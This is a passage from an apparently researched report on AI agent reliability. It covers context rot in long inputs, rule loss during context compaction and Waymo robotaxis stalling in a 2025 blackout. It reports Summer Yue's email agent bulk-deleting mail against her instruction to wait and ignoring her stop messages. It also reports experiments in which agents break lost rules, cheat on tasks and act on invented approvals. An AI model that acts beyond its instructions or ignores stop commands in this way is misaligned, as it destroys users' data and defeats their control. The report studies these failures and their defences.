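| Qwen3-8B | With noise | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | None added | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Clean | 35.9% | 27.5% |
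| Qwen3-32B | With noise | 37.7% | 32.1% |

Training with noise raised success on clean tasks by 1 to 2 points. The main drawback was longer output. On clean retail tasks, the smaller model wrote 3,923 tokens per task after noisy training, compared with 1,982 after clean training. On noisy retail tasks, it also wrote about twice as much but made fewer tool calls, 11.4 instead of 13.7. Performance may also have dipped slightly when noise first appeared in training.

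Training needs both clean and noisy attempts. When Chen and colleagues applied noise to every attempt, the smaller model succeeded on only 14.8% of clean delivery tasks, compared with 21.3% after training without noise. It also did worse on noisy tasks.

The researchers measured robustness with AgentNoiseBench, which several of them had helped to create. Much of the benchmark's noise was of types already used in training, unlike the damage in ImageNet-C. The gains show that training with noise helps an agent handle familiar types, but the agent may still fail when a tool goes wrong in a new way.

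## Language models given very long inputs

An agent's context fills with old messages, documents and tool outputs, but the next step usually depends on only a small part of them. Even if every sentence is accurate and the whole text fits in the context window, the model may answer worse than it would from the relevant part alone. Researchers call this context rot and disagree about its cause. Some attribute it to length itself and others to passages that compete with the one the model needs, but both explanations start from how the model divides its attention.

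### Attention as a weighted average

Language models contain attention heads, like those in Whisper's decoder, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. A head gives every earlier token a score for how well it matches the current one, then turns the scores into weights:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)).

Each token also has a value, a list of numbers that represents its content. The head outputs the weighted average of these values. The weights always sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it.

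Suppose a model with a single attention head has to find the code to a safe in a long document. The token with the code scores 10 and every other token scores 0. Since exp(10) is about 22,026 and exp(0) is 1, the code gets 22,026/23,026, or about 96%, of the attention weight when there are 1,000 other tokens.

| Other tokens | Weight on the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 neutral | 96% |
| 100,000 neutral | 18% |
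| 1,000 neutral and one rival with a score of 10 | 49% |
| 1,000 neutral and five such rivals | 17% |

A rival, such as an old note that gives a different code, takes as much weight as 22,026 neutral tokens, so five rivals do slightly more harm than 99,000 extra neutral tokens. Neutral tokens mostly weaken the right code, but rivals also add wrong codes to the average.

The loss of weight to a growing number of tokens is called dilution, and it depends on the gap between the evidence's score and the scores of the other tokens. If the evidence scored 15, it would keep 97% of the weight among 100,000 neutral tokens. When the text becomes *k* times longer, the evidence's score must rise by ln *k* to keep the same weight. For a hundredfold increase, that is a rise of 4.6.

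In real text, the scores of irrelevant tokens vary, and the highest of them tends to rise as the text gets longer. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of *σ*, the highest of *N* scores is roughly *σ*√(2 ln *N*). With *σ* = 2, that is about 7.4 for 1,000 tokens and 9.6 for 100,000, which is almost as high as the evidence's score. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) treats such near-ties as a cause of failure separate from dilution. It adds a third cause, in which an attention head can't tell two distant positions apart.

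A real model has many heads in many layers, and later layers may recover information that one head missed. The toy example therefore shows how extra text could do harm, but only experiments can measure how much.

### Chroma's test of 18 models

In *Lost in the Middle*, an early study, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models had the most trouble with evidence near the middle of a long text. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models, including the leading ones of mid-2025. The researchers hid a sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked the models a question about it. They tested eight lengths of text and 11 positions for the sentence.

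In this test, the position of the sentence in the text made no notable difference. In short texts, models usually found the sentence even when it was not very similar in meaning to the question. As the text grew longer, their accuracy fell faster when the question and sentence were less similar than when they matched closely.

The researchers then added distracting sentences. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the correct answer was to write every week. One distractor contained different advice, given by a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and distractors did more harm in longer inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models often gave confident wrong answers.

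Shuffling the sentences of the surrounding text improved performance, although it did not change the length. Chroma does not have an explanation for this.

A more realistic test used 306 questions about a user's past conversations. The models received either the full history, averaging about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of two events, although it did. Reasoning before answering helped with both versions, but the models still did better with the short one.

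The full history was longer and also contained more passages that resembled the answer, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of those passages. Chroma has a commercial interest in the result because it works on software that selects relevant text for AI applications.

### Problems with the facts intact

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate a model's ability to find evidence from its ability to use it. They rearranged short problems to put the facts first, then unrelated essays, then the question. In separate runs, they asked the models to copy out the facts and the question word for word.

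Llama-3.1-8B is an open model with a context window of 128,000 tokens. With 30,000 tokens of essays added to its input, it copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing would score about 25%.

The researchers then tried to remove the distraction. They replaced the essays with spaces, and in another version they put all the spaces before the facts, so that the facts were right next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler, so that the model gave it no attention but the facts and the question stayed as far apart as before. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each filler.

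| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Spaces | Spaces, facts beside question | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 variables | 96% | 85 | 48 | 20 | 50 |
| School mathematics | 88% | 12 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Multiple choice | 63% | 24 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Programming | 57% | 48 | 32 | 18 | 50 |

In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model wrote that *x*₂ equals 100 and then, three steps later, that it did not have the value of *x*₂. Du and colleagues conclude that input length alone harms performance, even when a model can find all the evidence and nothing distracts it.

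The copying test is weaker support for this than it seems. Copying and answering were separate requests, and a model that can copy a fact when told to may still give it little weight while solving a problem. Each experiment also ran only once.

Spaces did less harm to three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude Sonnet model. Gemini's score on school mathematics rose, and no score fell by more than 11 points except Claude's on multiple-choice questions, which fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. That is well below what guessing would score, so Claude may have stopped giving its answers in the required form.

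### Neutral filler and rival statements

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, keeping the text length fixed and changing only the filler. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing filler was similar sentences with other codes.

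The study measures loss as the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the right code without filler divided by its probability with filler. A loss of 0.69 means that the filler halved the probability. At 32,000 tokens, the model Qwen2.5-1.5B had these median losses, with random numbers as the neutral filler:

| Filler | Loss | Right code less probable by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.004 | 1.004 |
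| Neutral, masked | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Competing sentences | 4.76 | 117 |

With visible neutral filler, the model answered at least 96% of the questions correctly at this length. With competing sentences, its accuracy was between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from contradictions, such as a second code for the river. With texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time when the text had no contradictions and 25% to 52% of the time when it had at least one. Codes for other things made almost no difference.

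These figures overstate the models' weakness. If a text gives two codes for the river and nothing marks one as correct, even a perfect reader can only guess. If it splits the probability evenly among the right code and *k* others, its loss is ln(*k* + 1).

| Rival codes | Loss from an even split | Loss of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 2.48 |
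| 5 | 1.79 | 3.26 |

By this estimate, roughly half of the loss occurs because the question has no single answer, and the rest comes from the model. Chroma's distractors are better evidence that competing text can mislead a model, because a careful reader could tell the classmate's advice from the professor's.

Liu also measured how much attention the evidence received, using the eight heads that gave it the most weight in the short text. Over 126,473 trials, this measure explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss within each model, while length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the weight fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. The relationship may not be causal, since Liu never altered the attention to see whether the answers changed. In texts without contradictions, where there was little loss to explain, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

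### Length against competition

The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Change to the input | If length does the harm | If competition does the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More neutral text | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change when finding a code |
| A contradiction added at the same length | Little change | Accuracy falls | Falls sharply |
| Filler masked | Accuracy still falls | Accuracy recovers | Still falls |
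| Spaces added before the facts | Accuracy falls | Little change | Llama loses 7 to 20 points |

Liu found that masking neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler did no harm when visible. The likely reason is that masking leaves a gap of thousands of positions between the facts and the question, which models never see in training. If so, the gap could explain some of the accuracy loss in masking experiments. Those experiments had seemed to be the strongest evidence that length itself does harm, because hidden text can't compete for attention.

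The results from Du and colleagues partly fit this account. Masked filler harmed Llama more than visible spaces did on all four tasks, although it should have been less distracting. It harmed Mistral-7B, their second open model, less than visible spaces did on three of the four.

Spaces aren't a neutral filler either. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler and 57.5% with neutral text added to bring the input to 4,096 tokens. Masking that text lowered the score to 53.9%, and replacing it with spaces lowered it to 36.0%. Long runs of spaces may also be rare in training data.

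Length itself could still harm reasoning. Llama lost 21 points on multiple-choice questions with only 7,500 tokens of essays in the input, and ordinary essays are unlikely to contain much that competes with the facts in an exam problem. Liu tested visible neutral text on such questions only up to about 4,000 tokens and accepts that longer text may do harm. A useful next experiment would add 30,000 tokens of visible neutral text to reasoning problems and measure the model's attention to the facts. Competition is currently the better explanation when a model only has to find a fact, but the cause is unsettled when it also has to reason from that fact.

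### Current frontier models

Most of the evidence on the cause comes from open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Commercial models lost much less performance in the 2025 tests, and the best ones have improved since.

A common test, MRCR, places several similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to find a particular one, such as the third. It therefore measures resistance to competition, but unlike Liu's contradictory codes, each question has one right answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and All Things How, which takes its figures from Anthropic's own documentation, report these scores for the version with eight similar items:

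| Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000 to 512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000 to 512,000) | 73.8% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256,000) | 78.3% (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256,000) | 32.2% (1 million) |

These are the developers' own figures, and the input lengths differ, so the comparison between companies is only rough. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any effort setting, and customers may not use that setting.

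Simon Willison suggested on his weblog that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's continuing challenges, but the two Claude models are a reason for caution. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* described context rot as a known problem that the company was trying to reduce. The next version, Opus 4.7, was better at programming but much worse on the long-input test. Customers who upgrade a model therefore need to test it again on long inputs.

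Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, and reports that it scored 95.2% on GraphWalks with 256,000 to 1 million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. GraphWalks gives the model a long list of connections and has it trace a search through them, which requires more than finding one passage. Other models newer than Astra include GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists among that month's releases.

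The best current models can therefore find the right passage among similar ones in up to a million tokens, at least in tests. Du and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when the same reasoning problem comes with more text, which these tests don't measure. Results from small models are a useful guide to what can go wrong, but they probably exaggerate how often it happens in frontier models.

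### Selecting, moving and restating the evidence

The simplest remedy is to give the model less text. Chroma's comparison of 300 tokens with 113,000 shows the potential benefit, but people had already identified the relevant parts. A real search program will sometimes leave out the evidence. Let *r* be the chance that it keeps the evidence, *A* the model's accuracy on the short selection and *B* its accuracy on the full text. If the model can't answer without the evidence, selection improves accuracy when

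*rA* > *B*.

With *A* = 90% and *B* = 65%, the search has to keep the evidence at least 72% of the time. If a better model raises *B* to 88%, the requirement rises to 98%. Selection is therefore most useful for models that handle long inputs badly. At Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, it also cuts the cost of reading from $1.13 for the full history to 0.3 cents for the selection.

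Liu argues that removing duplicates and resolving contradictions should matter more than shortening the text, though the study did not test this as a remedy. If a company's files contain two prices for the same product, software can keep the more recent one. If the prices have the same date, it would be safer to show the model both and ask it to report the conflict.

Moving the evidence next to the question can also help. With 30,000 spaces in the input, Llama's score on adding variables fell 48 points when the facts came first, but only 20 when they were beside the question. Moving the evidence made almost no difference on multiple-choice questions. Like selection, this works only if someone knows which passages matter.

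Du and colleagues had the model find them. A first request asks the model to copy out the relevant passages. A second, separate request contains only those passages and the question, so the model solves the problem without the long text. This is also a simple way to split a task. Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics, with essays as filler, was as follows:

| Tokens of filler | One request | Copy first, then solve |
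|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

Accuracy rose by 5.6 points even without filler, so a small part of the gain may come from restating the problem instead of shortening the input. GPT-4o gained less. On the harder of two question-answering tests, its accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.4% with 32,000 tokens, and from 63.2% to 65.4% with 128,000.

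The method fails if the model copies the wrong passage, because the second request no longer includes the original text. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller open models did worse with the method when they had to pick out the relevant documents themselves.

A program could also cut a document into ten parts and question the model about each one. Each request would be short, but the model could miss an answer that depends on two distant parts. More parts would also mean more chances for a false answer. If the model wrongly reports an answer in 2% of the parts that contain none, ten such parts will produce at least one false answer 18% of the time. When the parts produce different answers, the program has to choose between them.

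OpenAI has added an experimental form of selection to Codex, its programming agent. Older agents relied on summaries when the context window filled up. With Astra, Codex can instead keep notes and search its earlier context for details missing from them.

### Warning signs

Input length is easy to measure because software can count the tokens before sending them. But length explained little of the loss in Liu's experiments, and a threshold that suits one model may not suit the next version. Length is most useful as a reason to run a further check.

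The model's attention to the evidence predicts errors better, but few people can measure it. Researchers can read it from an open model in a single pass, while customers of a commercial model usually see only the text of the answer. Measuring it also requires knowing where the evidence is. This is possible in a test, but a user who already knew the location could give the model only that passage. Developers can therefore use this measure to compare models and find their weak points before release, but it can't easily warn a user about a particular answer.

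Contradictions are easier to detect from outside the model. Before the model answers, a program can search the input for statements that give different values for the same thing, or ask a second model to search. The program can also require the answer to include a quotation and check that it appears in the source. This catches invented evidence, but the quotation may come from a distractor. The check would also have missed many of Llama's errors, because Llama could copy the facts perfectly and still answer wrongly.

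A model's reply doesn't reliably show whether the model has failed. The Claude models in Chroma's test often abstained, which gives a user reason to look again, but Claude Sonnet 4's claim that the dates were missing was false. A program can respond to such a reply by searching for the dates and asking again with a shorter text. When a GPT model confidently gave the professor's advice as the classmate's, nothing in the answer would have prompted a second attempt.

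## The email agent that lost its instruction to wait

Long inputs can make a model less accurate even when they fit in its context window. When an agent's history no longer fits, the surrounding software has to shorten it and may remove an instruction that still applies. Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, believes her email agent lost its instruction to wait this way in February 2026.

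### What Yue reported

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands on its owner's computer and can connect to services such as email. It ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, it had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest which messages to delete or archive, but added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, February 23, 2026).

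The agent began removing mail in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows a command to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of messages to keep. She asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, told it at 6:01 not to do that, and told it to stop at 6:02 and 6:03. It kept issuing commands until she ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes. The agent later reported that it had trashed or archived hundreds of messages. A conference speaker quoted in Fortune (2026) exaggerated the loss, saying that the agent had deleted her entire inbox.

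Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which removed her instruction. Nobody has confirmed this independently. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* attributes both the event and its cause to her. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, an unsigned account, points out that neither the session logs nor an analysis by the developers is public.

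When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just restated the rule. Another possible cause is a leftover standing instruction to be proactive. Yue had tried to delete all such instructions but said she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

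The later stop messages may have failed because of how OpenClaw recognised them. The loss of the original instruction does not by itself explain that failure. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told Yue the software had a built-in response to a plain "stop". Her messages all contained other words. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) show that the next version added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", which match two of her three commands. If the older version passed those messages on as ordinary text, the model could respond only when it next read the conversation. One of the agent's commands also included a comment about looping until everything old was gone, and such a loop can keep deleting mail without further input from the model. This account fits the screenshot, but it is also unconfirmed.

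### How compaction works

The software counts the tokens in the conversation and starts compaction when the history reaches *αL* tokens, where *L* is the size of the context window and *α* is the fraction of it that triggers compaction. With a window of 128,000 tokens and a trigger of 80%, that is about 102,000 tokens. If each email takes 500 tokens, a test inbox of 50 messages uses 25,000 tokens and never triggers compaction, while a large inbox triggers it after about 200 messages. Success on the small inbox would therefore not show what happens after compaction.

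Next, the software prompts a language model, usually the one doing the work, to summarise the conversation. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces OpenClaw's prompt for this step in full. The prompt specifies that the summary should cover the goal, the user's constraints and preferences, the progress so far, the main decisions, the next steps and any other information needed to continue. The software then replaces the old history with the summary. In the paper's tests, histories of 100,000 tokens shrank by a factor of 182 on average, to a few hundred tokens.

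When many programs summarize a conversation, they keep the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and some also keep the last few turns. Files on disk aren't affected. An instruction the user gave once in the chat usually survives only if the summary repeats it.

The next compaction works from the earlier summary, so a lost rule stays lost unless someone states it again. If each summary keeps a rule with probability *k*, independently of the others, the rule survives *m* compactions with probability *k*ᵐ. At *k* = 80%, it survives five compactions about 33% of the time.

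OpenClaw's prompt explicitly asks for constraints, yet models often leave them out of their summaries. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs a prohibition only to continue correctly. An agent can carry on without its instruction to wait, but it has to start again if it loses its list of sorted messages. Obeying a prohibition also leaves few traces in the history, which contains hundreds of lines about sorting mail and perhaps one about not deleting it.

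A rule's position also affects whether the summary keeps it. When gpt-oss-120b summarized a long history of tool use with OpenClaw's prompt, it kept 36% of rules stated at the start, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the rule's distance from the request for a summary, which comes last. Yue gave her rule before the agent read the large inbox, so it would have been far from that request.

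### Experiments that remove or restore the rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. Each task gave the agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later made a request that would naturally lead it to break the rule. Each model ran each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action.

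| Condition | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule visible in the full history | 0% |
| History compacted | 30% |
| History compacted, rule restored word for word | 0% |

For five of the models, Chen also had a language model judge whether the rule was still present after compaction. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it was lost. These counts include runs with hostile input, so they are better evidence of what happens after a rule is lost than of how often ordinary summaries lose one.

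A further test separated the effect of the missing rule from the effect of length. The model GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when it received a summary that omitted the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Wang and colleagues tested a much longer history, of 100,000 tokens. There, gpt-oss-120b chose the permitted one of two actions 65% of the time when the rule was at the start, compared with 98% when they placed the rule after a summary. A larger context window would therefore delay compaction but would not guarantee that the model obeys an old rule.

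The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. On a subset of the tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points but violations of common safety norms by only 6, because models often refuse requests that violate those norms without being told to. Yue's instruction resembles a company-specific rule, since deleting old mail is normally helpful.

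Chen deliberately made the summaries very short. When the length limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The headline figure of 30% therefore depends partly on how short the summaries were.

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation more closely. They gave gpt-oss-120b tools for listing, reading and deleting email, asked it to suggest deletions, and told it not to act until they said so. After 100,000 tokens, they compacted the history with OpenClaw's prompt and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted mail afterwards in 30 of them.

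| Summary | Sessions | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the rule | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Dropped the rule | 75 | 28 (37%) |

The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five different messages, so they are not 100 independent trials. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions. This may be partly because the summary changed the agent's goal. In one session, it turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional mail and spam, which conflicts with an instruction to wait. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it cannot establish what happened on her computer.

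A broader test by the same researchers covered chats, tool use and long research tasks. On average, the methods kept only 17% of the rules, but that includes two methods that do not write summaries and kept almost nothing. Summaries by language models kept about 23%, though results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini, using OpenClaw's prompt, kept 98% of the rules in research tasks but 7% in chats, which the researchers had assembled from many separate conversations. No method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 rules that people had written in real programming requests.

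### Good scores with missing rules

A developer who measures only whether an agent finishes its task may not notice these losses. Salle and colleagues ran agents on three demanding sets of tasks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from their behaviour, and training small language models. They triggered compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6's and GPT-5.4's scores barely changed. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when compaction came earliest and about 0.60 when it came later.

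The program-building tasks had three rules against cheating: the agent could not copy the original program, use the internet, or submit something derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Some of that rise may reflect which models' runs lasted long enough to produce later summaries, since the models differed greatly. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

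The scores held up because the agent could recover its progress by rereading its own files, but it could not recover the rules this way because they existed only in the conversation. The study does not show that losing the rules caused cheating. In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, and an agent already breaking a rule might be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them, far more than in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The models and the mix of instructions differed, and many of the real instructions described the product. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about which features to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

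### Summaries that add rules

A summary can also contain permissions or prohibitions that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave agents tasks with a separate record of which actions were allowed, and two AI readers compared the agents' summaries with that record. On new tasks, the readers confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b, and false approvals in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. These rates are probably too low, because the AI readers saw only summaries that a simpler program had flagged, and a human check found cases they had wrongly rejected.

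Some inventions were based on real events. In one task, the software rejected an agent's request to publish to the wrong place, and the summary misreported this as a general requirement for approval. In another, a colleague approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but the summary still described it as valid.

To test whether such sentences affect behaviour, Chu reran the agents from the moment of compaction with the invented sentences replaced by neutral text. In the planned test of invented restrictions, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and in 119 with the edited ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Removing false approvals reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120, but Chu chose that comparison after seeing the results. A later set of runs showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48.

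A vague sentence in the agents' instructions about some actions needing approval was part of the cause. Chu replaced it with one explaining where such requirements come from. On new tasks, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

### Preserving the rule and enforcing it

Compaction is easier to detect than fog on a camera, because the software does it itself. The program could tell the user that it has shortened the conversation and list the rules it has kept. Explicitly asking the model to keep the rules also helps a little and takes almost no extra work. Wang and colleagues took a general summary prompt and added a sentence asking the model to preserve every lasting constraint. The share of constraints kept in chats rose from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another,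 so most were still lost.

Pinning keeps a copy of the rule outside the summary and restores it word for word after each compaction. In Chen's main test, this reduced violations to zero for all seven models and used only about 47 tokens. Agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. A person or program must first recognise the rule, and the method works only for rules that can be quoted. People who can put text into an agent's input may still be able to override a pinned rule by claiming that it no longer applies.

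After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her rule into a file called MEMORY.md. According to Tom's Hardware, the contents of this file survive compaction, but that protects a rule only if the software loads it again afterwards. Chen found that compaction did not increase violations of rules in the preserved system message, but it raised the violation rate by 45 percentage points for rules delivered as memory entries within the conversation.

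Wang and colleagues automated the choice of what to pin by having a small language model read each user message and extract any lasting rule into a separate list, which the software attached to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules, and the agent then chose the permitted option 93% to 96% of the time. Reading the user messages in a 100,000-token history took between 0.03 and 13 seconds.

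The extractor did worst on rules about actions, the kind Yue had given. It captured 88% of them on average and 83% in chats. It also has instructions to skip any rule that might not apply if the user changed the subject. Yue's request to wait concerned one inbox, so the extractor could skip it if it followed those instructions strictly. The published procedure includes no step for removing rules from the list, so a prohibition might remain after the user has lifted it.

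Pinning and extraction also leave the final decision to the model. In the inbox experiment, the agent sometimes deleted mail even when the rule was in its context. A pinned instruction to wait for approval gives little protection if the summary falsely states that the user has approved. Chu found that adding the true permissions to a summary only partly overrode a planted false approval.

Software can enforce approval by refusing to delete anything until the user has confirmed that action. Then, even if the agent forgets the instruction to wait, it can't delete anything without confirmation. According to CoClaw, OpenClaw's documentation already describes plans that wait for a user's approval, but there is no evidence that Yue was using this feature.

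The main drawback of asking for confirmation is the time it takes the user. Confirming 500 deletions at 5 seconds each takes about 42 minutes. Approving one list is quicker, although a user may not read a long list carefully. The rule for acting or handing over helps decide when a check is worthwhile. If an unwanted deletion takes two hours to repair and happens in 13% of sessions, the expected loss is about 16 minutes per session, so a one-minute review is worth doing. If it happens in 0.5% of sessions, the expected loss is 36 seconds, which is less time than the review takes.

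Enforcement fails if the agent has another way to perform the action. Yue's agent used typed commands, so a confirmation step in a separate delete tool would not have stopped it. It is safer to give the agent an account that can read mail but can't move or delete it until the user grants permission. This works for actions that software can identify, but following an instruction such as "explain your reasoning before you change anything" still depends on the model.

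A stop control also works better outside the model. A filter that matches exact phrases would miss urgent messages worded differently, while one that reacts to any message containing "stop" would interrupt the whole job when a user writes "stop archiving letters from my bank". A stop button on the phone would avoid both problems, as long as it also ended commands that were already running.

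## The robotaxis that overwhelmed their human helpers

Unlike Yue's email agent, driverless taxis in San Francisco caused trouble by waiting for approval. The taxis belong to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. When a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city on December 20, 2025, many of the cars sent confirmation requests to human helpers at about the same time, and some stood in the road until they got an answer.

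### The evening of December 20

A fire at an electrical substation caused the power cut. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the outage became significant at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when it affected about 130,000 customers.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it should proceed. The agent gives advice but does not drive the car. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these confirmation requests created a backlog.

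Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. The city's own records appear in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic signals are already out |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
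| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of trouble with driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both describe these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Some of the stops had other causes,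 such as ordinary congestion.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency crews had to move stalled cars in at least four of them, although Waymo knew of only two such cases. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The overload had spread from Waymo's remote agents to its hotline and then to the city's dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual.

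### What remains unestablished

Axios reported that the power cut had also disrupted mobile networks, and several experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with their helpers. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith offered three possibilities, all of which he labelled as speculation: the cars might have lost contact, they might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly.

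Waymo blames the backlog and does not mention a network failure in its published accounts. Agents answered requests throughout the evening, so a complete loss of contact seems unlikely, but patchy coverage could have lengthened the waits. The spike also came at about sunset, and darkness may have made the junctions harder to judge, though Waymo has not named it as a cause.

Waymo has not published the number of requests, the length of each wait or the number of agents on duty that evening. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on February 17, 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At first the company also withheld the number of stalled cars, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later, but not their locations or durations.

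### How a queue of requests grows

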